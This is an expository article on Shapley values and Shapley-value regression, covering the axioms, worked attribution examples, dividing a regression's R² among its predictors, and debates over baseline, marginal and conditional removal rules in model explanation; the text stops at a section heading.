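# Shapley-value regression for predicting and for explaining predictions, with its use on graph neural networks

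## The Shapley value and the models it is applied to

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the participants who jointly produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can obtain by acting together. Economists have since used it to share the costs of joint projects, and political scientists to measure voting power. Machine-learning researchers use it to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. Computing the shares exactly takes a very large number of model runs, so they often estimate them with a weighted linear regression on a sample of those runs. Some researchers build the same regression into the training of a neural network, which then returns the shares along with the prediction.

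Suppose a bank's credit model takes an applicant's income, debts and years in employment and returns a 32% risk of default. The applicant wants to know how much the debts contributed to that figure. If the model is a weighted sum, its weights give the answer. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of the debts depends on the income, and no single number inside the model gives their contribution. The Shapley value provides one by comparing the model's outputs with and without the debts, for every combination of the other inputs. It is usually a post hoc explanation, computed after training for a model with no built-in explanation.

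### Turning a prediction into a game

A player is whatever receives a share of the prediction. In the credit model, the players are the three features (input variables). A coalition is a subset S of the players that are present while the others are absent, and the game is the rule v that gives a number v(S) to every coalition. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2021) describes several explanation methods that build their game from a single prediction, where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. The players can also be neurons or training examples, and v(S) can be a model's accuracy over a whole dataset.

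A model usually cannot run with inputs missing, so the game also needs a removal rule, a way of filling in the absent features. The simplest rule replaces their values with those of a baseline, a fixed reference input. Changing the removal rule changes the game and so, in general, the Shapley values. The game must also output a single number, so for a classifier with several classes, *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) treats each class score as a separate game, which gives every feature one share per class.

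A small model with three features shows the whole calculation:

f = 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3

The input to explain is x = (1, 1, 1), for which the model returns 10, and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). Three players form eight coalitions, including the empty one.

| Features present | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
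| 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 10 |

Game theorists normally set the value of the empty coalition to zero. A model run on its baseline usually returns a nonzero value, such as the average default risk, so the amount to divide is v(all players) minus v(no players), which is 10 here.

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S with i) minus v(S), the change in value when i joins. Feature 1 adds 4 to any coalition. Feature 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition but adds 6 to the coalition that contains feature 3, because the product x2·x3 is zero unless both features are present. This 6 is an interaction, a part of the output that a group of players produces together and no smaller group produces.

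When features interact, the obvious ways of assigning shares can fail to add up to the prediction. If each feature receives what it adds alone, the shares are 4, 0 and 0, which leaves 6 units of the prediction unassigned. If each receives what the prediction loses when only that feature is removed, the shares are 4, 6 and 6, which add up to 16 instead of 10. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes the same fault in the old economic principle of paying everyone their marginal contribution to the full group, since the payments need not sum to the total.

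### Averaging over joining orders

Shapley's remedy was to average over the orders in which players can join. His later account, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), arranges the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and gives each player the expected marginal contribution to the players who come before. It is as if people entered a room one at a time and each received credit for the change on arrival. With three players, the average covers six orders.

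| Joining order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The Shapley values are therefore 4, 3 and 3. Each row adds up to 10 because its contributions cover every step from the empty coalition to the full one, so the averages also add up to 10.

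Many orders repeat the same comparison. Feature 1 joins an empty room in both of the first two rows, for example. Collecting the repeats gives the subset form of the value, in which n is the number of players and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i:

φ_i = Σ_S ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

φ_i is the Shapley value of player i, |S| is the number of players in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3·2·1). The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, because those members can be arranged in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Equivalently, the Shapley value is player i's expected marginal contribution to S when the size of S is drawn first, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and a coalition of that size is then drawn at random.

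For feature 2 the formula has four terms. The empty coalition has weight 1/3 and a marginal contribution of 0. The coalition containing only feature 1 has weight 1/6 and contribution 0, and the coalition containing only feature 3 has weight 1/6 and contribution 6. The coalition of features 1 and 3 has weight 1/3 and contribution 6. The weighted contributions sum to 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, as before.

Shapley values differ between features that can substitute for one another and features that only have an effect together. In one of Shapley's examples, each player owns a left or a right glove, and a pair is worth a dollar but a single glove is worth nothing. With two right gloves and one left, the owner of the left glove receives 2/3 of the dollar and the other two receive 1/6 each. The model f = x1·max(x2, x3), evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, gives the same game, with feature 1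 as the left glove. Removing feature 2 alone would not change the prediction, but the Shapley value of feature 2 is 1/6 because in one of the six orders it arrives after feature 1 and before feature 3. A feature's Shapley value can therefore differ from the effect of removing that feature alone.

### The four axioms

The usual argument for averaging over orders is a theorem that it is the only rule with four properties that seem reasonable in a fair division.

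*Efficiency.* The shares add up to v(all players) minus v(no players). In the example, 4 + 3 + 3 = 10.

*Symmetry.* Two players receive the same share if their marginal contributions are equal for every coalition that contains neither of them. Features 2 and 3 meet this condition, and each receives 3.

Under the *null player* property, a player who never changes the value of any coalition receives zero. If the model had a fourth input x4 that did not appear in its formula, x4's share would be 0 and the other shares would not change.

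*Linearity* means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two. The running example is the sum of the models 4·x1 and 6·x2·x3. The shares are (4, 0, 0) in the first and (0, 3, 3) in the second, which again add up to (4, 3, 3). For the same reason, when a prediction is the average of two models' predictions, its Shapley values are the averages of the two models' Shapley values.

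Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms on the class of all games, and that this rule is the average over joining orders. Hart gives the modern statement in *Classical Cooperative Theory II*. Some texts count three axioms because Shapley originally combined the null-player axiom with efficiency. Many also use additivity, which is only the "sum of two games" condition, where others use linearity.

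Linearity is the least obvious of the four as a principle of fairness, and Hart reports that game theorists consider it a strong assumption. The economist Peyton Young showed that it is unnecessary. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985) keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is again the only rule that qualifies. In place of monotonicity, the proof needs only the weaker condition that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions, as Young had observed in an earlier working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982).

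Machine-learning papers often cite this version and call monotonicity "consistency". For example, Alkhatib and colleagues credit Young with the result that the Shapley value is the only solution with local accuracy (their name for efficiency), missingness (the null-player property) and consistency. Their list omits symmetry, without which the solution is not unique. A rule that always gives players their marginal contributions in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 has all three listed properties, but in the running example it returns 4, 0 and 6, which are not the Shapley values. Hart also notes that Young's proof relies essentially on symmetry. Anyone who checks axioms to prove that a method returns Shapley values must therefore check symmetry too.

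When player j leaves the game, player i's share changes by the same amount as j's share would if i left. This reciprocity is also useful when reading an explanation. Removing feature 3 lowers feature 2's share from 3 to 0, and removing feature 2 does the same to feature 3's share. Feature 1's share does not change when either is removed. According to Hart, this condition and efficiency together also uniquely determine the Shapley value.

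All these theorems take the game v as given. They establish that only one division meets their conditions for that v, but not whether v is a sensible description of the model.

### The cost of an exact answer

The formula uses the value of every coalition, and n players form 2^n coalitions. Each value v(S) appears in every player's sum, so evaluating each coalition once is enough to compute all the players' Shapley values. The number of model runs still doubles with each added player.

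| Players | Coalitions, 2^n | Time at one millisecond per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.008 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 12 days |

Alkhatib and colleagues give the count as 2^n − 1, which leaves out the empty coalition. The formula also uses that coalition's value, but with a fixed baseline, one run provides it for every prediction. The table covers a single prediction and assumes one run per coalition. A removal rule that averages over many replacement values multiplies the number of runs again. The running example doesn't need these runs, because the model's formula is known and linearity gives the answer in one line. For a model that is available only through its outputs, an exact answer generally requires all 2^n values, so estimation is the practical choice with more than about 20 or 30 players.

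### Graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that connect pairs of them, such as atoms and chemical bonds in a molecule, or papers and citations in a library. Each node has a list of features, such as an atom's element and charge. A graph neural network (GNN) turns these features into a representation, a list of numbers for each node, and updates it layer by layer through message passing. In each layer, the network combines the representations of each node's neighbours, for example by summing them, and passes the result together with the node's own representation through a learned function. After one layer a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, after two layers also on their neighbours, and so on. The nodes whose features can affect a given node's representation form its receptive field. Some GNNs predict something about a single node, such as the subject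 of a paper, from that node's final representation. Others predict something about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, using a readout that turns all the node representations into one prediction. The players in a GNN's game can be features, nodes, edges or groups of these. If the players are atoms, a molecule of 30 atoms has about a billion coalitions.

### Two meanings of "Shapley value regression"

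The term "Shapley-value regression" refers to two procedures that use the same formula but otherwise have little in common. In statistics and market research, it means dividing the fit of a regression among its predictors. The players are the predictor variables, and v(S) is the share of the variance in the outcome that a regression on the predictors in S explains. An analyst who wants to know how much price, service and location each matter to hotel guests' ratings fits a regression for every subset of the three and applies the Shapley formula to the results. The result is a single set of shares that explains the regression over the whole dataset.

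In machine learning, the phrase usually refers to a way of calculating Shapley values for any kind of model. Covert and Lee use it in this second sense. Each row of the regression is a coalition, written as zeros and ones for absent and present players, and the target is v(S). In the running example, the coalition of features 2 and 3 becomes the row (0, 1, 1) with target 6. With suitable weights on the rows, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values 4, 3 and 3. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* also uses the phrase in this sense. Its network learns to output the Shapley values through such a regression, then adds them up to make its prediction.

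## Dividing the fit of a linear regression among its predictors

Statisticians applied Shapley's formula to linear regression long before machine-learning researchers applied it to single predictions. In this older use, the players are the predictors, whose weighted sum predicts an outcome, and v(S) is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors in S explain. The analyst fits a new regression for every subset and so needs no removal rule. R² is zero with no predictors, so the predictors' Shapley values add up to the R² of the full regression.

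Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed these shares in their 1980 textbook *Introduction to Bivariate and Multivariate Analysis*. They added the predictors one at a time, recorded the rise in R² at each step, and averaged each predictor's increments over all possible orders. Others later arrived at the same calculation independently. Pintér, in *Regression games*, credits Chevan and Sutherland (1991) with the first use, eleven years after the textbook, and notes that they did not recognise their method as the Shapley value until Stufken pointed it out in 1992. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, started from game theory and, according to Pintér, did not know of Chevan and Sutherland's paper or Stufken's. Pintér also proves that the Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies Young's axioms on the games that regressions can generate, which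 does not follow automatically from the same result for all games.

### A case with two predictors

For example, two standardised predictors (each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) might have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome. A regression on one predictor has an R² equal to that predictor's squared correlation with the outcome, which is 0.36 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A regression on both has an R² of (0.36 + 0.25 − 2·0.5·0.6·0.5) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.413.

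| Predictors in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| first | 0.36 |
| second | 0.25 |
| both | 0.413 |

The first predictor adds 0.36 if it enters first and 0.163 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 0.262. The second predictor adds 0.25 if it enters first and 0.053 if it enters second, so its share is 0.152.

The ordinary least-squares coefficients are 0.467 and 0.267. Each gives the change in the predicted outcome, in standard deviations, when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays fixed. The coefficients do not divide R², but multiplying each by its predictor's correlation with the outcome gives two terms that add up to R², here 0.280 and 0.133. Lipovetsky (2006), in *Entropy Criterion In Logistic Regression And Shapley Value Of Predictors*, calls these terms net effects and notes that they can turn negative when predictors are correlated.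 Grömping (2015) observes that most users want shares that cannot be negative. Shapley shares cannot be negative because adding a predictor never lowers R² on the data used for fitting.

Correlated predictors also make the coefficients unstable. Suppose the two predictors had a correlation of 0.95, and their correlations with the outcome were 0.60 and 0.55. The second predictor's coefficient would be −0.21. If its correlation with the outcome were 0.59 in a new sample, its coefficient would become +0.21, while its Shapley share would only rise from 0.153 to 0.176. In Lipovetsky's survey of 403 bank customers, satisfaction with the timely posting of payments has a correlation of 0.34 with overall satisfaction but a slightly negative coefficient in the regression on all eight predictors.

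### Turning the shares back into coefficients

Lipovetsky and Conklin also wanted a regression whose coefficients agreed with the shares. Mishra (2016), in *Shapley value regression and the resolution of multicollinearity*, gives the formula and credits it to Lipovetsky. For standardised variables and any coefficients a, the share of variance explained is a sum with one term per predictor:

a_j · (2·r_j − Σ_k r_jk · a_k)

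Here r_j is the correlation of predictor j with the outcome, and r_jk is the correlation between predictors j and k (1 when k = j). At the least-squares solution, the inner sum equals r_j, so the term reduces to the net effect. The adjustment replaces the least-squares coefficients with ones that minimise the sum of the squared differences between each predictor's term and its Shapley share.

For the two predictors above, this changes the coefficients from 0.467 and 0.267 to about 0.42 and 0.32, and R² falls from 0.413 to 0.411. The new net effects do not exactly match the Shapley shares, because the shares add up to the highest possible R², which only the least-squares coefficients reach. An exact match is possible only if the least-squares net effects already equal the shares.

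Mishra's example has stronger correlations. It uses 13 samples of Portland cement and predicts the heat released during setting from the percentages of four compounds. The percentages sum to nearly 100, so any three almost determine the fourth.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with heat | 0.731 | 0.816 | −0.535 | −0.821 |
| Least-squares coefficient, standardised | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.043 | −0.160 |
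| Shapley share of R² | 0.249 | 0.291 | 0.135 | 0.307 |
| Adjusted coefficient, standardised | 0.324 | 0.343 | −0.268 | −0.349 |

The regression explains 98.2% of the variance, but none of its four coefficients is statistically significant at the 5% level. The compound x4 receives the largest Shapley share even though its coefficient has a p-value of 0.84. On its own, x1 explains a fraction 0.534 of the variance. It adds an average of 0.291 to one other predictor and 0.161 to two, and it adds 0.010 to all three. The Shapley share of x1 is the mean of these four numbers, 0.249.

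After the adjustment, every coefficient has the same sign as the predictor's correlation with heat, and R² falls to 0.964. Mishra considers the negative coefficients of x3 and x4 a serious concern on chemical grounds, so the adjustment did not make them scientifically plausible. Mishra also considers the method increasingly impractical beyond 10 or 12 predictors, because the number of regressions doubles with each added predictor. For analysts who need both importance and coefficients, *Predictor relative importance and matching regression parameters* recommends a less computationally demanding index based on an orthonormal decomposition of the data.

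### Do the adjusted coefficients predict better?

Coefficients from Shapley-value regression cannot give a higher R² than least squares on the data used for fitting, because least squares maximises R² there by construction. They could still predict new cases better if they vary less from sample to sample. Ridge regression, the standard remedy for correlated predictors, works this way. It penalises large coefficients, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates more stable.

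The evidence for such an advantage comes mainly from the method's developers and their colleagues. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2010), in *Reply to the paper 'Do not adjust coefficients in Shapley value regression'*, state that the adjusted model "yields efficient predictions" and cite a comparison with least squares, stepwise and ridge regression. In another 2010 article, they cite a dozen years of use in hundreds of research projects, which is evidence of usefulness to clients but does not measure accuracy on new data. Nowakowska (2010) used a simulation to compare the method with least squares on bias, stability and accuracy, and found the Shapley version superior under some conditions. Nowakowska worked at the same market-research company as Lipovetsky, who was guest editor of the issue. This evidence does not establish a general advantage over ridge regression.

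Adjusting the coefficients may also be unnecessary for prediction. Morris and Lieberman (2015), in *Prediction, Explanation, Multicollinearity, and Validity Concentration in Multiple Regression*, found that correlation among the predictors did not affect the accuracy of least-squares predictions under the conditions they considered. The errors in two unstable coefficients can cancel when the predictors keep moving together. The case for adjustment is therefore stronger when someone has to interpret each coefficient.

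Grömping and Landau (2010) argue in *Do not adjust coefficients in Shapley value regression* that adjusting the least-squares coefficients is unnecessary and can mislead. A coefficient can be correct even when its sign differs from that of the predictor's simple correlation with the outcome. Suppose doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so that severity and dose have a correlation of 0.8, and their correlations with recovery are −0.7 and −0.4 respectively. Least squares gives dose a coefficient of +0.44 because, among equally sick patients, those on higher doses recover better. The Shapley adjustment changes this coefficient to about −0.11 and lowers R² from 0.56 to about 0.44. An analyst who reads the adjusted coefficient as the effect of the dose would conclude that the treatment is harmful.

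### Predictors with a coefficient of zero

Objections to the shares themselves usually start from a predictor that adds nothing to the full regression. In the two-predictor case, if the second predictor's correlation with the outcome is lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, its coefficient becomes exactly zero. Its correlation with the first predictor (0.5) times the first predictor's correlation with the outcome (0.6) already accounts for the 0.3. R² is 0.36 with or without the second predictor, but its Shapley share is still 0.045, an eighth of the total, because it explains 9% of the variance when it enters first. The null-player axiom does not require a zero share here, since it applies only to players who add nothing to any coalition.

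That share is misleading for someone choosing which variables to measure. In 2005, Feldman proposed an alternative called proportional marginal variance decomposition. It also averages over orders, but it uses the data to weight them unequally, so that a predictor with an estimated coefficient of zero receives nothing. Grömping recommends both this measure and the equal-weight average in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R*.

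The defence of equal weights is that a zero coefficient rules out only a direct effect. Suppose staff training improves a hotel's service and better service raises its ratings. Training can then have a coefficient of zero once service is in the regression, even though it is a cause of the ratings. The same correlations could arise if training had no influence and good hotels did more of it. Regression on observational data cannot distinguish these two cases, and averaging over both orders of adding the predictors gives training some credit in either case. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether the analyst wants to credit indirect influence that the data cannot confirm.

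A predictor can also receive a share when it is uncorrelated with the outcome. In an example from Pintér, the first of three predictors explains nothing alone, but adding it to the second raises the explained variance from 1/4 to 1/3 because it accounts for variation in the second that is unrelated to the outcome. Its Shapley share is 0.022 of the 0.4 that all three predictors explain together.

### Transforming R² so that contributions add up

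Jialai She's *Beyond Additivity* (2025) makes a different criticism of the R² game, arguing that Shapley's framework implicitly assumes additivity and gives distorted shares without it. In the two-predictor example, the separate R² values sum to 0.61 but the joint value is 0.413, so no fixed pair of contributions reproduces the value of every coalition. The paper overstates the requirement, because the Shapley value also exists for games with interactions. Additivity matters if the analyst also wants the shares to predict the values of the smaller coalitions.

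The proposed method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR), estimates an increasing function T that makes T(v(S)) close to the sum of the members' contributions on the new scale. In the example, raising each R² to the power 2.5 makes the values nearly additive. The separate values become 0.078 and 0.031, which sum to 0.109, and the joint value becomes 0.110. The first predictor then has 71% of the total, compared with 63% under the ordinary shares. The same method covers games in which a coalition is worth only as much as its best member, because a very high power makes the largest contribution dominate the sum.

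SISR does not need a formula for T. It alternates between two steps, using the coalition weights under which an ordinary regression returns the Shapley values:

- With the contributions fixed, it sorts the coalitions by value and finds the non-decreasing T values closest to the summed contributions, averaging neighbours that are out of order.
- With T fixed, it moves the contributions in the direction that reduces the squared error, keeps the s largest in absolute size, sets the others to zero, and rescales the result so that the squares sum to 1. The analyst sets the limit s or uses a statistical criterion to choose it.

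The rescaling prevents the trivial solution in which everything is zero. It also stops the final contributions from adding up to R², so they are not Shapley values of the original game.

In simulations with three relevant features, SISR found all three at low noise. With 25 features and the highest noise level, it found 62% of the relevant features, and the similarity between estimated and true contributions fell to 52, where 100 is perfect alignment. Selecting irrelevant features does not lower the 62% figure, and the limit s allowed SISR to select more than three features.

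The paper also reports that SISR attributions change little when the measure of model performance changes. On Boston housing data, replacing the negative mean squared error with an exponential version of it turned distance to employment centres from a minor feature into the leading one under ordinary Shapley values, but left the SISR attributions nearly the same. Much of this stability follows from the design, because the two measures rank the coalitions identically and the SISR fitting problem uses only the ranking of the values.

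She studied R² itself by varying the correlation among 15 predictors and the number that mattered. Higher correlation made the estimated T more curved, and irrelevant predictors produced breaks in it, even when the predictors were independent and only two mattered. With independent predictors, R² is exactly additive in an unlimited sample, so the breaks in that case must come from the finite sample or from the fitting procedure.

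In the prostate-cancer example, the outcome is tumour volume, and one of the eight predictors is whether the cancer has invaded the seminal vesicles. Ordinary Shapley shares rank this predictor third, with more than 10% of the total, while SISR gives it almost nothing. The paper counts this in favour of SISR because the predictor has a p-value of about 0.6 in the full regression and standard selection methods drop it. But these checks measure what the predictor adds to the other seven, not how much credit it should receive for the variance it shares with them. A defender of equal-weight averaging could therefore accept the results and still give it more than 10%.

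## Deciding what the model sees when a feature is absent

Unlike the R² game, the game for a single prediction needs a removal rule, and the analyst must choose one before estimating any shares.

In the running example, f = 4·x1 + 6·x2·x3, and a baseline of zeros gives features 1, 2 and 3 shares of 4, 3 and 3. Absent features can instead be treated as independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, with v(S) as the model's average output over their values. The empty coalition is then worth 3.5, and the shares of the remaining 6.5 are 2, 2.25 and 2.25. Feature 1 goes from the largest share to the smallest, although the model and the input are the same.

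### Three removal rules

Let x_S be the values that the features in S take in the input being explained, X a random input from the data, and "rest" the features outside S. E is the average over the random values.

- Baseline rule: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where b is a fixed reference input
- Marginal rule: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]
- Conditional rule: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

For an applicant with a high income, the marginal rule fills in the debts of random applicants, while the conditional rule fills in the debts of applicants with the same income. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". The two rules are the same when the features are independent, because income then carries no information about debts.

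The marginal rule is also an average of baseline rules. Because Shapley values are linear, using each row of the data in turn as the baseline and averaging the resulting Shapley values gives the marginal Shapley values.

### A model with a copied feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example to separate the marginal and conditional rules. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, and x2 is an exact copy of x1. Both are 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half. For the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these values:

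| Features present | v(S), marginal rule | v(S), conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

The amount to divide is 0.5 in both games. Under the marginal rule, feature 2 never changes the value of a coalition, so feature 1 receives the whole 0.5. Under the conditional rule, knowing x2 is as informative as knowing x1. Whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.25.

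The conditional rule thus gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. This violates the requirement that a feature that never affects the output of f must receive zero, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call Dummy. The null-player axiom, which applies to the game rather than to f, still holds because adding feature 2 to the empty coalition raises its value in the conditional game. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) concludes that the uniqueness theorem cannot justify calling any one value the Shapley value of a prediction, since each removal rule has its own and the results can differ widely.

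Sundararajan and Najmi also found that both rules can violate symmetry. Take f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each equals 1 or 2. If x1 equals 2 with probability p and x2 equals 2 with probability q, the shares for the input (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q. These differ whenever p and q differ, even though f is symmetric in its inputs. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable, because the value further from its mean contributes more to the output's deviation from the mean. With a fixed baseline of (1, 1), both shares are 1. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline rule and give a separate uniqueness theorem for it, with axioms that refer to the model.

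### The result for linear models

For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature i has a simple form:

φ_i = β_i · (x_i − μ_i)

β_i is the feature's coefficient and μ_i is its mean. When feature i joins any coalition, β_i·x_i replaces the average term β_i·μ_i and nothing else changes, so every marginal contribution is the same. The formula holds under the marginal rule however strongly the features are correlated, and under the baseline rule if the baseline is the mean input. Under the conditional rule, it holds for independent features but generally fails for correlated ones.

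*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input (1, 1, 1). The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of ρ and feature 1 is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8, features 2 and 3 receive 2.4 and 2.6, and as the correlation approaches 1, both values approach 2.5.

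### The argument for ignoring the dependence

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between income and debts in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, one sets it by hand and leaves the others unchanged. Setting the income field to a new value does not alter the debts field, so the absent features should keep their ordinary distribution. In their 2017 paper on SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley explanations, Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) by the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition a theoretical mistake, and they object to later work that "improves" the package by estimating the conditional rule more closely.

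*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warns that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. It reports that its method comes closer to the true Shapley values, which it takes to be the conditional ones. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and found large errors in the conditional values, but they took the marginal rule's formula, β_i·(x_i − μ_i), as the correct answer. Neither comparison can settle which rule is right, because each measures error against values that one of the rules defines.

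A third position applies the causal argument to the real-world quantities that the features represent. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal graph to fill in absent features as they would be after an intervention on those quantities. In its two-feature linear examples, the result equals the marginal Shapley values if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional Shapley values if the features influence each other in a cycle.

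### Unrealistic inputs

The marginal rule can combine values that never occur together, such as a body weight of 20 kg with a height of 190 cm. Such inputs are absent from the training data, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to avoid the rule, and they tested the rule on outliers whose cause they knew. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, classified every point correctly, so a good explanation should give those five features the largest shares. The marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional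 values failed far less often.

The errors arose because filling in values from other rows mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, which created new outliers during the calculation. This test is better evidence than the linear tests, since its correct answer does not come from either rule. A defender of the marginal rule can reply that the shares describe how the forest responds to its inputs, including strange ones, rather than how Frye and colleagues made the outliers, which is what the correct answer reflects.

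A developer can also mislead an auditor by changing how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when the sex field changed. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional value stayed similar. The marginal value was accurate because the sex field no longer affected the output. But other fields carried much of the same information, so an auditor who looked only at the marginal value could wrongly conclude that the predictions no longer depended on information about sex.

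The conditional rule detects this indirect dependence for the same reason it credits the copied feature. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received a conditional share because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. Such a share can reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute through a proxy, but it cannot distinguish this from direct use of the attribute.

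### The choice of a baseline

A single reference input can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that a baseline of all zeros can produce counterintuitive shares because zero often has no special meaning. If a model adds 1 unit per degree Celsius, temperature receives a share of 20 on a 20-degree day. The same model rewritten in Fahrenheit gives it 37.8, because 0 °F is −17.8 °C. The mean is a less arbitrary reference, but a feature equal to its baseline always receives a share of zero. A person of average height and weight therefore gets no share for either, even if the model relies heavily on both. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that the choice of baseline affects how one should read the results, but researchers have studied it much less than the calculation that follows.

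Every attribution compares the prediction with some alternative, and a chosen baseline makes that alternative explicit, although *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers the average output a more intuitive starting point than the output for one chosen input. Alkhatib and colleagues mention an input commonly used as a threshold. For example, a bank could use an applicant who just qualifies for a loan as the baseline. The shares would then divide the difference between that applicant's score and a refused applicant's score.

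### Computing each rule

Computing exact Shapley values for ten features takes 1,024 model runs with the baseline rule and about 102,400 with the marginal rule if it averages over 100 data rows. Neither rule requires a model of the data.

The conditional rule does, because few rows match the input exactly on several features at once. Simply averaging over matching rows works for a handful of yes-or-no features. For other data, researchers have used several approximations:

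- If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the absent features have a known distribution given the present ones. Its mean is μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S), where Σ holds the covariances, and the analyst samples from it.
- Aas and colleagues also weight each data row by how close it is to the input on the features in S. The weight is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is a scaled distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. This works best with few features.
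- Frye and colleagues train a generative network to produce plausible values for the absent features.
- They also train a surrogate, a second network that receives only the features in S and learns to predict the original model's output. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the conditional average, so the surrogate learns v(S) directly.

Frye and colleagues scored the estimates by their squared difference from the model's output on the complete input. On drug-use data where they could calculate the best possible score, 0.0436, the surrogate scored 0.0441, the generative network 0.0536 and marginal filling 0.0634. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative network. An analyst must retrain the surrogate for every new model but can reuse one generative network for all models that use the same data.

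### Matching the rule to the question

Chen and colleagues argue that the marginal rule suits questions about the model and the conditional rule suits questions about the data. A developer debugging a model can use the marginal rule to find which inputs its output depends on. A baseline is also useful if the developer can compare a faulty prediction with a correct one.

Chen and colleagues also recommend the marginal rule for a person who wants reasons for a decision. They trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set them to their means one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one. This follows almost directly from the linear formula, because the model's log odds fall by exactly β_i·(x_i − μ_i) when feature i is set to its mean. The result confirms that marginal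 shares identify the inputs that affect the decision, but it does not show that an applicant could change them. A bank that wants to check for indirect discrimination needs the conditional values too.

When the goal is to learn about the data, the model is only a means of finding relations in it. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional rule gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Marginal values gave similar results when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six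 hours on a laptop. For linear models, changing the regression may therefore be more practical than using the conditional rule.

### Features bound by relations in a database

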